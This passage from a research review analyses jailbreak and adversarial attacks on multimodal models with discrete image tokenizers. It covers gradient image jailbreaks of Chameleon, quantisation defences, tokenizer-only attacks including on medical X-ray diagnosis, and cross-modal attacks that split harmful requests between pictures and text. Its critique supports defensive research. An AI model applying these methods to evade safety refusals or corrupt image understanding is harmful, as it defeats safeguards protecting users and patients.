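Rando and colleagues built on the 2018 work to make what they describe as the first end-to-end gradient attack on this type of model. In place of quantisation, they used a tokenizer shortcut, a small network trained to approximate it with a smooth function. They tried two versions. The embedding shortcut converts each of the encoder's vectors directly into an embedding of the kind Chameleon's language model receives. The one-hot shortcut assigns a weight to each possible code and gives the language model the weighted blend of those codes' embeddings.

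The attack optimises images to make Chameleon begin its answer by agreeing to the request. A model that has started to comply usually continues, so the attack only has to control the opening words. Rando and colleagues did not limit how strange the image could look.

| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Optimised for each request, stand-in active | Same inputs, real tokenizer | One input for all unseen requests |
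|---|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| Text, GCG | – | 63.8% | 50.0% |

In the second column, image attacks succeeded on 57 of 80 requests (71.3%) and text attacks on 51 (63.8%), a difference that could easily be chance.

The difference in computation is clearer. Both attacks took about 100 steps to succeed, but an image step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, while GCG tests 512 candidates at every step. Rando and colleagues estimate that the image attack needed about 38% of GCG's computation, although it optimised 1,024 tokens instead of 20. They count only the added tokens, but GCG also has to process the request again for every candidate, so the true gap may be wider. The estimate also leaves out the one-off computation for training the shortcut, which would narrow the gap.

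For the last column, Rando and colleagues optimised a single input on one set of requests and tested it on a separate set of 80. The best embedding-shortcut image worked on 72.5% of the 80, and optimising on 20 requests was no better than optimising on 10. An attacker could compute such an image once and attach it to any request.

### What the 72.5% figure measures

The abstract gives 72.5% as the main result. Its meaning depends on whether the shortcut was still active when Rando and colleagues tested the images. If it was, the language model received smooth approximations that may not match any sequence of real image codes.

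According to the captions, the shortcut was active for the 70.0% and 71.3% results and for the accompanying tests of two possible defences, circuit breakers and perplexity. When Rando and colleagues switched the shortcut off and let the real tokenizer process the same images, the success rate fell to 47.5% for the one-hot version and to zero for the embedding version. On the unmodified model, therefore, optimised text succeeded more often than optimised images (63.8% versus 47.5%).

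The embedding shortcut was most likely active for the 72.5% result, although the paper does not specify the condition. That image was optimised using the shortcut, and images optimised the same way for individual requests failed on all 80 requests with the real tokenizer. Rando and colleagues also compare the 72.5% directly with their results from when the shortcut was active.

Anyone who can insert a shortcut into Chameleon has its weights and could instead remove its refusal direction, which worked better than any of these images. A jailbreak image is more useful against a copy of the model that the attacker can query but not alter, such as one hosted by a company. That copy would use the real tokenizer, so the relevant figure is 47.5%, which is still high.

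The worked example shows how an image can succeed with a stand-in but fail with the real tokenizer. Suppose the model complies once the loss falls below 2.5, and the stand-in passes the vector through unrounded. At 1.4 the loss is $(3 - 1.4)^2 = 2.56$, which is still too high, but at 1.45 it is 2.40, so the attack appears to have worked. The real tokenizer rounds 1.45 to zero, which raises the loss to 9. The one-hot shortcut probably has this problem less because it blends the embeddings of real codes, while the embedding shortcut can produce vectors that resemble none of them.

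Athalye and colleagues had warned about this problem. Their method uses the real step to compute the output and the stand-in only for the gradient. When they used the stand-in for both, the attack was either completely ineffective or many times weaker. From their description, Rando and colleagues appear to have used their shortcuts for both. If so, the zero result comes from a poor match between the shortcut and the tokenizer, not from the strength of quantisation, and a better attack might well exceed 47.5%.

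The one-hot result also depends heavily on tuning, which is a reason for caution in the other direction. Across the six values Rando and colleagues tried for one setting, success with the real tokenizer ranged from zero to 47.5%. They reported the result for the best value, which they seem to have chosen using the test requests, so the reported success rate may be too high. They describe the attack as a first attempt with significant room for improvement.

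### Quantisation as a defence

Q-MLLM, the defence by Zhao and colleagues, is an adapter-based model with quantisation added between the image encoder and the language model. It produces only text and does not use a shared discrete stream. One codebook has 16,000 entries for image patches. Another has 128 entries for the whole image, and the model uses it to reject toxic pictures before answering.

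Zhao and colleagues tested this defence with two published gradient attacks, ImgJP and VAA, and two sets of ready-made harmful images. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model resisted. Q-InstructBLIP is a version of the same defence built on InstructBLIP.

| Model | ImgJP, slight distortion | ImgJP, unlimited distortion | VAA, unlimited distortion | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
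| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.5 | 26.2 | 50.0 | 43.0 | 64.8 |
| Q-MLLM-7B | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 60.2 | 33.2 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 66.4 |
| Q-InstructBLIP | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 87.8 |

VAA succeeded on one of 40 requests against Q-MLLM-7B, but the model also answers that request without an image, so neither gradient attack made the model answer any additional requests. Q-MLLM's language model is Llama 2, according to the paper, while LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, so part of Q-MLLM's lead over LLaVA-1.5 might come from that difference. But the InstructBLIP results suggest that the defence itself made a large difference.

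These results provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to the quantisation. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues reran the gradient attack on a sample request with three step sizes. With the usual size, the loss fell for about 250 steps and then stopped falling. With larger steps, the loss changed more but took longer to settle, and with smaller steps it barely changed. They did not try an attack that used a stand-in designed for the codebook.

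Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the stalled attacks is also incomplete. They say that quantisation blocks the gradient, but a complete block would have left the image unchanged and the loss flat from the start. Some gradient evidently got through, perhaps because the model was trained with an approximate gradient through the codebook and the attack code reused it. They also say that small steps are too weak to move a vector from one code to another. In the worked example, one small step did not cross the border but two did, so small steps fail only if the estimated gradient vanishes or keeps changing direction.

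Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence has only obscured its gradients, and Q-MLLM's results match at least three of them:

- Attacks with unlimited distortion should always succeed, but ImgJP never did.
- More distortion should help the attacker, but ImgJP's success rate was zero at every level.
- Attacks that use the model's gradients should do better than those that don't, but FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which need no access to the model, succeeded slightly more often.

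These signs are weaker evidence for a language model than for a classifier, because an attacker allowed unlimited distortion can always fool a classifier by turning a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, while there may be no image that makes a given language model comply. The third comparison also uses different sets of requests. Still, the pattern resembles the defences that failed in 2018 closely enough that Q-MLLM's perfect scores need to be checked with an attack designed for it. Zhao and colleagues offer no guarantee against attacks that use random search instead of gradients.

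### Attacks on newer models with discrete codes

Bhagwatkar and colleagues came closest to such a test on recent models when they used the straight-through estimator to attack whole systems built on discrete image tokenizers. The systems included UniTok-MLLM, which combines the UniTok image tokenizer with the language model LLaMA-2-7B, and FuseLIP, which turns images and text into vectors for classification and search and does not generate answers. The attacks could change each pixel only slightly, measured on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

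| System and task | Average accuracy, no attack | Pixels changed by up to 2 | Pixels changed by up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok-MLLM, questions about images | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| FuseLIP, classification and retrieval | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| UniTok alone, classification | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Quantisation did not stop these attacks, even though the changes were far smaller than the unlimited distortion that Q-MLLM withstood. But making a model answer a question wrongly is easier than jailbreaking it, because any wrong answer will do, while a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of response that the model was trained to avoid.

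Bhagwatkar and colleagues also made UniTok-MLLM write text of their choosing. Given slightly altered photographs, it produced an insult, a false warning that financial markets were crashing and a request to transfer money, instead of captions. They show only a few examples and report no success rate, and they asked only for captions, which the model has no reason to refuse. Still, the examples show that an attacker can use gradients to control what a language model writes even when the image reaches it through a codebook. This makes it less likely that quantisation alone accounts for Q-MLLM's perfect scores. Either its codebook is unusually hard to attack, or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

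Nobody appears to have published a gradient-based jailbreak of Emu3, Tar or Apertus 1.5, so the only jailbreak success rates for a shared discrete stream are those for Chameleon. Rando and colleagues expected the attack to behave differently on newer models, partly because Chameleon is overly cautious. A less cautious model might be easier to jailbreak, or might comply so readily that an attacker would not need to optimise an image.

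### Does a jailbreak image work on other models?

An attacker without access to a model's weights could optimise an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. This is called transfer. Rando and colleagues optimised images on Chameleon-7B and tested them on Chameleon-30B, the larger model in the same family, and on a LLaVA-1.6 model based on Llama 3.

The images had no effect on Chameleon-30B, which gave no unsafe responses and refused 98.8% of the requests, the same as without an attack. On LLaVA, they raised the success rate from 8.8% to 10.0%, which is one more request out of 80. Text from GCG transferred better. Its highest success rates were 41.3% on LLaVA and 6.3% on Chameleon-30B.

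The one-hot images are the better test of whether image attacks transfer between models. Those optimised for individual requests worked 47.5% of the time on Chameleon-7B with its real tokenizer, but none of them worked on Chameleon-30B. The embedding-shortcut images had already failed on Chameleon-7B once the real tokenizer was restored. The transfer tests must have used each target's normal image processing, because the shortcut imitates Chameleon-7B's embeddings, which are meaningless in another model. The embedding-shortcut images would therefore probably have failed even on an exact copy of Chameleon-7B.

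Jailbreak images also transfer poorly between models that do not quantise images, so quantisation is not needed to explain this failure. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 adapter-based models. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model, usually within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. The image had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Optimising an image on eight models at once produced one that worked on all eight but no others.

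Schaeffer and colleagues then tested cases where transfer should be easier. They took four models that started from identical weights and differed only in how much extra image data their developers had used for training. An image optimised on the first model raised the rate of harmful and helpful answers in the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% in the first. Images also transferred partly to later versions of the same model, but less well the longer its training continued. They did not transfer between models trained in one stage and otherwise identical models trained in two. Two Chameleon models of different sizes are less alike than these models, so one would expect transfer between them to fail with or without image codes.

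Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, offer an explanation based on LLaVA-1.5. They found that jailbreak images sit at very narrow low points of the loss, so shifting the model's weights by as little as 0.0002 could make an image stop working. The images also came to rely on fine pixel patterns with little visible meaning, which another model may process differently. This might also help explain why the embedding shortcut fails, since rounding a vector to the nearest code is another small change, and an image that depends on exact values would stop working.

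Poor transfer may not protect models for long. When Lin and colleagues moved attack images to a LLaVA-1.6 model, the standard attack succeeded on 35% to 70% of requests, depending on the set of requests, and their improved version succeeded on 44% to 73%. Their test allowed many attempts per request, which makes success easier than in the other two studies. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, also report strong transfer, using images designed not to depend on the details of a single model.

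Neither result settles the question for models with a shared discrete stream. Cui and colleagues describe their targets as language models extended with vision encoders. Lin and colleagues include an "early-fusion" category, but it contains Llama 3.2 Vision, which has a separate image encoder. A proper test would optimise an image on one version of a shared-stream model, with the real tokenizer in place, and try it on a version with slightly more training. Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer in that situation, which also arises when a company fine-tunes an open model and puts it online.

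## Attacks on the image tokenizer alone

Attackers fit a jailbreak image to one language model, which may be why it seldom works on another. They can avoid depending on a particular language model by attacking the image tokenizer instead. In a shared discrete stream, the language model receives an image only as the tokenizer's codes, so if the tokenizer picks the wrong codes, no later step can recover the right ones.

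Text is harder to attack this way. A text tokenizer splits characters by fixed rules, so changing the tokens requires changing the characters. An image tokenizer is a neural network, and its output can change a lot when an image changes in ways people don't notice. Image tokens are therefore less reliable than text tokens, even when both share one vocabulary.

Image tokenizers are small, and developers reuse them. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* compares tokenizers with 0.1 to 0.8 billion parameters, and trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Chameleon's tokenizer. The model in *Liquid* (2024) also uses Chameleon's tokenizer, and Apertus 1.5 uses Emu3.5's. An attacker with a copy of a public tokenizer can work out which codes an image will produce in any model that uses it, as long as the attacker resizes the image the same way the model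 does.

Models without discrete codes have a similar weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the image encoder of a vision-language model. The attack made one such model mistake a tank for an ambulance.

### How a small change switches a code

Suppose a tokenizer describes each 16-by-16-pixel block with a single number $h$ instead of a vector, and its codebook has two entries, 0 and 10. The nearest-code rule puts the border at 5. One block of a photo has $h = 4.6$, so it gets the code for 0.

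Suppose also that brightening any one of the 256 pixels by one step changes $h$ by 0.002, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. An attacker changes every pixel by only two steps out of 255, always in the direction that raises $h$. Together these changes raise $h$ by 256 × 2 × 0.002 ≈ 1.02, to 5.62, so the block now gets the code for 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move $h$ by only about 0.06.

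Quantisation can hide a change or enlarge it. If the block had started at $h = 1$, the attack would have raised it to 2.02, which still rounds to 0, so the change would have disappeared. Because the block started at 4.6, an increase of about 1 became an increase of 10 after rounding. The size of the increase after rounding depends on the distance between codebook entries. With entries of 4 and 6, the same attack would also have switched the code, but the rounded value would have changed by only 2.

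### Attacking without the language model

Bhagwatkar and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs only the tokenizer's encoder. They don't choose new codes directly, because that choice has no gradient. Instead they look for a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that moves the pre-quantisation vectors as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x) \rVert_2^2$$

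The condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. A limit of 2/255, for example, lets each pixel change by up to two brightness levels. The attack doesn't use the codebook, the correct answer or the language model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried measuring the distance after quantisation, but this was usually less effective.

The large accuracy losses described earlier came from a different attack, which uses gradients from the whole system. The table compares it with the tokenizer-only attack. The first two rows are averages over three datasets, and the third is for Imagenette, a set of easily recognised objects.

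| System and task | No attack | Tokenizer only, limit 2/255 | Whole system, limit 2/255 | Tokenizer only, limit 4/255 | Whole system, limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, classification | 84.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| UniTok-MLLM, questions about images | 66.9% | 39.2% | 10.0% | 34.9% | 6.4% |
| FuseLIP, classification | 93.6% | 70.5% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 0.0% |

The tokenizer-only attack was almost as strong as the whole-system attack when UniTok classified images by itself, because the system contained little besides the tokenizer. It was much weaker when another network read the codes. Even at a limit of 16/255, UniTok-MLLM answered about 30% of questions correctly, perhaps because it could guess some answers from the question. The whole-system attack can lower accuracy further because it pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, such as "maybe", instead of only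 corrupting the picture.

Both of the larger systems partly resemble a shared discrete stream. UniTok-MLLM, from *UniTok* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), learns with a single next-token loss, but its image codes reach the language model through a projector. The model in *FuseLIP* (Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues, 2025) uses one transformer with a single vocabulary for text and images, but it cannot generate text.

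### Steering a caption

An attacker can also try to make the model misread an image in a particular way, by changing the image until its vectors are close to those of a target picture. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used pixel changes of at most 4/255 to make UniTok-MLLM describe a train at a station as a panda in a zoo, and a police officer on a motorcycle as a cyclist near the Eiffel Tower. They show a few such examples and give no success rate.

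This method controls what the model appears to see, but not the exact words it writes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also needed gradients from the language model to make it write a chosen sentence, such as the request to transfer money.

Misread images and wrong captions don't show that an attack can overcome a model's refusals, because nobody asked the model for anything harmful. UniTok-MLLM probably wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests either, since Ma and colleagues started from a base version of Llama 2 and list no safety training.

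Fooling the tokenizer may be a poor way to get harmful help. If an attacker alters a photo of a pipe bomb until its codes resemble those of a kitchen tap, the model won't refuse to discuss the picture, but it will talk about taps. Suppose instead that an ordinary-looking photo produces the codes of a page of harmful instructions. A person checking the photo would miss the instructions, but the model would receive roughly the same codes as it would from the page itself, and should refuse about as often. Researchers haven't tested either case. The danger is clearer for people who rely on the model's description of an image.

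### Why counting changed codes misleads

The number of changed codes seems a natural measure of how much damage an attack does. Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted the changes for two sizes of TiTok, the tokenizer that FuseLIP uses, which turns an image into 128 codes. They separated attacks that made FuseLIP fail from those that did not:

| Limit on pixel change | Small model, failed attacks | Small model, successful attacks | Larger model, failed attacks | Larger model, successful attacks |
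|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.8 | 124.5 | 118.3 | 122.8 |
| 4/255 | 125.4 | 127.4 | 126.0 | 127.0 |

At the higher limit, even failed attacks changed 125 or 126 of the 128 codes on average. FuseLIP must therefore tolerate many code changes, presumably because different codes can represent similar content.

Codes also change without an attack. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) decoded images that a model had generated and ran them through the tokenizer again. 66% of the codes stayed the same, compared with 99.5% of the tokens in a similar test on text. After heavy JPEG compression 31% matched, and after a horizontal flip 1% did, even though a flipped photo still shows the same objects. These figures are for an older tokenizer called Taming, but the team reached similar conclusions with Chameleon. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive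 Image Generation Models* (2025) describes the same mismatch.

The number of changed codes may be more useful for sound. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Trade offs between capacity and robustness in neural audio codecs*, found that the changes an attack made to audio codes correlated strongly with errors in the transcribed speech. For images, the number is conclusive only when it is zero, because an attack that leaves the codes identical can't affect the language model that receives them.

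### Retraining the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also developed a defence, adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder. For each training image, they run a short version of their own attack to find a damaging change. They then adjust the encoder so that its vectors for the altered image match those the original encoder gave for the clean one:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta) - h_i^{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

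Here $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training images, which need no labels. The codebook and the language model stay the same, so developers can put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining anything else. One pass through ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos, was enough to train the encoder.

The next table shows average accuracy under the stronger, whole-system attack. The rows differ in the size of the pixel changes used in training.

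| Limit in training | UniTok, no attack | UniTok, attack at 2/255 | UniTok, attack at 4/255 | UniTok-MLLM, no attack | UniTok-MLLM, attack at 2/255 | UniTok-MLLM, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

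Training at 4/255 lowered UniTok's clean accuracy by less than two percentage points and raised its accuracy under the weaker attack from zero to 60.3%. Training with larger perturbations gave more protection up to a point, but 16/255 gave worse results than 8/255 on every reported measure. In the caption examples, the retrained tokenizer also kept UniTok-MLLM's descriptions close to the real picture.

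The defence takes fairly little compute. In the small FuseLIP system, one training step took 1.17 seconds per image, compared with 2.56 seconds for adversarial training of the whole system, because it updated 25.8 million parameters instead of 68 million. The saving should be greater with a language model of several billion parameters. Training the whole system gave higher accuracy under attack on the task used in training, 79.4% against 64.4%. But when the researchers put the tokenizer from that training back into FuseLIP, the system's clean accuracy on one image-retrieval task fell from 71.8% to 15.2%. With the encoder-only version, it was 60.4%. The published comparison seems to mix two sizes of FuseLIP, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

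The tokenizer-only attack makes the retrained encoders look much safer than they are. UniTok trained at 4/255 classified 62.5% of ImageNet photos correctly under that attack at the same limit, but only 10.5% under the whole-system attack. For the larger FuseLIP model with an encoder trained at 8/255, the tokenizer-only attack changed no codes at 4/255. The whole-system attack at that limit cut Imagenette accuracy from 89.6% to 48.8%, which it could do only by changing codes, so the tokenizer-only attack was too weak to find changes that were possible.

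### Medical images and path-dependent failure

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) extended this work to diagnosis in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. They tested four tokenizers on 256 chest X-rays, 256 retinal photographs and 256 images of skin lesions. UniTok and MedITok share an architecture, but MedITok was trained on medical images. LlamaGen VQ-16 has a single codebook, while FSQ has no codebook and instead rounds each component of a vector to fixed levels.

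A decoder can turn a tokenizer's codes back into a picture, which a classifier then diagnoses. Loughzali and colleagues call this the reconstruction path. On the token path, a simple classifier reads the quantised vectors directly. Path-dependent failure means that an attack can ruin the diagnosis on one path but leave it largely intact on the other.

The paper uses two main attacks. The supervised attack uses the correct diagnosis and follows gradients through the tokenizer, decoder and image classifier. The tokenizer-only attack pushes each vector towards and then past the nearest border between codes. Both have a limit of 2/255, which could mean either one or two steps of brightness because the paper describes it in two ways.

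The scores are AUCs, averaged over the three types of image. An AUC is the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen diseased image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 0 means the system gets every comparison wrong.

| Tokenizer | Reconstruction path, no attack | Supervised | Tokenizer only | Token path, no attack | Supervised | Tokenizer only |
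|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the two attacks break opposite paths, but only MedITok fits this description well. On the token path, the two attacks did similar damage to UniTok and FSQ, and the supervised attack did more damage to VQ-16. The supervised attack targeted the picture classifier, so less damage to the token path is to be expected. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues targeted UniTok's own classification, they reduced its accuracy to zero. The picture classifiers were just as easy to fool without a tokenizer in front of them, so the tokenizer is not solely responsible for the collapse on the reconstruction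 path.

A test on one path is still not much evidence about the other. MedITok had the best token-path score without an attack but the worst with one, and its medical training did not make it more robust than UniTok.

### Same number of changed codes, different harm

Loughzali and colleagues also ran a control attack that stops pushing a vector once its code changes. On MedITok, it changed 99.3% of the codes, slightly more than the full attack's 98.6%, but moved the vectors less than half as far. The token-path AUC was 0.868 with the control and 0.239 with the full attack. This is much stronger evidence against counting changed codes than the FuseLIP figures are, because the two attacks changed almost the same number of codes and differed mainly in how far they moved the vectors.

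They repeated the comparison on LLaVA-Med, a medical model that gives text answers to questions about images. *Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding* (2025) describes using MedITok as the model's image encoder. This design uses an adapter instead of a shared discrete stream. The table covers 99 cases in which the model correctly named the type of image or the body part before the attack.

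| Limit on pixel change | Codes changed, full attack | Still correct, full attack | Codes changed, control | Still correct, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% | 59% | 99.5% | 96% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% | 13% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 98% |

The attack also changed diagnoses without access to the question or the language model. At the highest limit, LLaVA-Med reported disease in all seven healthy retinas that it had previously judged correctly, and missed disease in three of ten diseased ones. It called all six malignant skin lesions benign but only two of ten benign ones malignant. For each type of image, the errors were mostly in the same direction, so the model may have given a default answer when it could no longer interpret the picture, but there are too few images to conclude more.

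These results may not carry over fully to Chameleon or Emu3. Neighbouring codes have similar codebook vectors, so swapping one for the other barely changes the input to a classifier that reads those vectors. Chameleon's language model receives only the index of each code and has to learn which codes are alike. FuseLIP's tolerance of changed codes suggests that a model can learn this, but a swap between neighbouring codes could still do more harm in a model that has learned it badly.

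### Testing whether the robustness is real

None of the six defences that Loughzali and colleagues tried protected both paths for every tokenizer. Adding random noise to the pixels came closest. At a limit of 8/255, it raised MedITok's AUC under the tokenizer-only attack from 0.104 to 0.828 on the token path and from 0.697 to 0.889 on the reconstruction path. It also helped UniTok but did almost nothing for VQ-16 or FSQ.

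Another defence adds noise at the quantisation step and takes a majority vote over repeated runs. It has a mathematical guarantee that small changes won't alter the result, but that result can be wrong. With FSQ, at least 98% of results on two of the datasets had the guarantee, while accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing. The supervised attack still reduced the AUC to zero for every tokenizer.

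Loughzali and colleagues tested fine-tuned encoders and decoders as defences. These appeared to work against attack images made in advance, with reconstruction-path AUCs between 0.858 and 0.996. When they attacked the defended systems directly, using a straight-through gradient to get past quantisation, the AUC fell to about zero for every tokenizer except FSQ, which kept some of its accuracy on two datasets. They conclude that the defences had only obscured the gradients.

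That explanation may be too specific. Unlike the old attack, the new one took the defence into account and targeted the diagnosis instead of the tokenizer's vectors. The fine-tuned encoders resisted attacks that used the objective they had trained on, with average AUCs of 0.800 to 0.915, but failed against attacks that used other objectives. They may have learned to resist only one kind of attack, as the retrained UniTok encoders partly did.

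Adversarial fine-tuning can still help despite this failure. Loughzali and colleagues trained on 128 images, with a different loss from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who used all of ImageNet. With the encoders from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, about half of UniTok's classifications stayed correct under a whole-system attack that had reduced the original's accuracy to zero.

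## Attacks that pass a request between image and text inside one model

When a model both draws and reads images, an attacker can lead it to put part of a harmful request into a picture, then ask about the picture in words that look harmless alone. The attacker can also have the model elaborate a request in words and then draw the result. These attacks may not require gradients or altered pixels. As with the multi-turn edits and combined images that Lee and colleagues tested, a safety check that examines one step at a time may miss the whole request. Moving part of a request between words and pictures would not help an attacker if the model's refusals covered both alike.

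### From picture to words

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Unsafe by Reciprocity*, tested both directions on BAGEL and Janus-Pro. They argue that the coupling between understanding and generation is itself a structural weakness.

In the first direction, the model splits a harmful request into a description of how the dangerous object looks and a question that no longer names the object. It draws the object from the description, then answers the question with its own drawing as input. The target model does every step, including the splitting, so a model that reliably refuses harmful text requests could stop the attack at the first step by declining to split the request.

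Without an attack, BAGEL gave unsafe answers to 47.9% of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public dataset, and Janus-Pro to 35.8%. The attack raised BAGEL's rate to 89.6% and Janus-Pro's to 92.7%.

To measure how much the image contributes, Wang and Huang also gave the models the question and the description together as text, without the image. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for five benchmarks. The last two columns give the difference between the full attack and the text-only one, in percentage points and as a share of the attack's total effect.

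| Model and benchmark | No attack | Split in words only | Split, with generated picture | Added by picture | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, AdvBench | 47.9 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 12.5 | 30% |
| BAGEL, JailbreakBench | 59.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 6.0 | 26% |
| BAGEL, HarmBench | 69.8 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 6.5 | 51% |
| BAGEL, MM-SafetyBench | 19.6 | 32.7 | 45.8 | 13.1 | 50% |
| BAGEL, SafeBench | 40.2 | 45.0 | 63.2 | 18.2 | 79% |
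| Janus-Pro, AdvBench | 35.8 | 81.4 | 92.7 | 11.3 | 20% |
| Janus-Pro, JailbreakBench | 35.0 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Janus-Pro, HarmBench | 62.5 | 68.3 | 86.0 | 17.8 | 76% |
| Janus-Pro, MM-SafetyBench | 12.5 | 34.5 | 41.7 | 7.1 | 24% |
| Janus-Pro, SafeBench | 29.0 | 47.0 | 59.0 | 12.0 | 40% |

On AdvBench, splitting the request in words alone produced four-fifths of the full attack's rise in Janus-Pro, and the generated picture added the remaining 11 points or so. The picture's share varies a lot between benchmarks. Over all 1,688 requests, the picture added about 12.5 points in each model, which was a third of the total rise in Janus-Pro and nearly half in BAGEL. So the picture does seem to matter, but rewording alone accounts for at least half of the rise.

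Some of these differences are too small to interpret. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, so BAGEL's 6-point difference there amounts to six answers. The paper also gives two figures, 72.5% and 76.5%, for the same Janus-Pro condition on HarmBench. The words-only version may also have been at a disadvantage, because its question refers to an image that isn't there.

The 12.5-point gain might not depend on what the picture shows. When Wang and Huang left the AdvBench requests whole and attached an image, Janus-Pro's rate rose from 35.8% to 53.5% with random noise and to 54.8% with an unrelated picture. Noise added nearly 18 points, more than the generated picture added after splitting. The two effects may not be additive, but a generated picture could help the attack partly just by being an image. A picture that Janus-Pro drew from the whole request raised the rate further, to 66.4%, so content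 probably matters too.

BAGEL behaved differently. Noise raised its attack success rate on AdvBench to 55.8%, but an unrelated picture lowered it to 27.9%, and the model's own drawing of the request lowered it to 37.9%. Unrelated pictures also lowered the rate on three of the other four benchmarks. The noise result fits Wang and Huang's claim that arbitrary visual inputs already increase attack success, but the results for these pictures do not. The result looks more like those of the blank-image experiments, where an image with no relevant content made some models stricter and others looser.

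Wang and Huang did not pair the split question with an unrelated picture, or with a picture of the right object from another image generator. Without the second comparison, their experiment can't show that the weakness comes from the coupling inside one model, because a model that only reads images might fail in the same way when given the same picture.

### Does the model have to draw the picture itself?

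*The Plot Twist* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a related attack called NarrativeAttack, originally named STAR-Attack. The target model draws two scenes, one from before a harmful event and one from after it. It then has to choose the question that best fits the scenes from a list, and answer it. The list includes the harmful request in its original wording, so the attack relies on the story around the request to weaken text refusal, not on hiding the request from it.

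On AdvBench, the share of unsafe answers rose from 12.9% to 94.6% for Janus-Pro, from 38.1% to 92.3% for BAGEL and from 0.8% to 88.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack can retry up to three times after a safe answer, which gives it an advantage over a single plain request. The baselines for Janus-Pro and BAGEL are well below Wang and Huang's for the same benchmark. The two studies judged answers with different versions of Llama Guard, so their success rates can't be used to tell which attack is stronger.

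Guo, Du and colleagues then varied the source of the pictures, using a version of the attack that fits in one turn:

| Source of the pictures | Janus-Pro, AdvBench | Janus-Pro, HarmBench | BAGEL, AdvBench | BAGEL, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target model | 85.0% | 75.3% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| The other unified model | 83.7% | 74.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 85.4% | 73.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |

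The only sizeable gap is on AdvBench, where BAGEL was less vulnerable to Janus-Pro's images than to its own. Stable Diffusion's images worked as well as BAGEL's, so the gap may be due to the quality of Janus-Pro's images. The attack also succeeded 83% to 90% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-14B, which can read images but not generate them.

The attack on Janus-Pro didn't need pictures either. It succeeded 74.6% of the time on AdvBench with only the written descriptions of the scenes, compared with 72.1% with only the pictures and 85.0% with both. On HarmBench the three rates were within two points of each other. Guo, Du and colleagues accept that the weakness isn't specific to unified models, but argue that such models make it easier to exploit because the attacker doesn't need a separate image generator. The evidence supports this claim better than Wang and Huang's stronger one.

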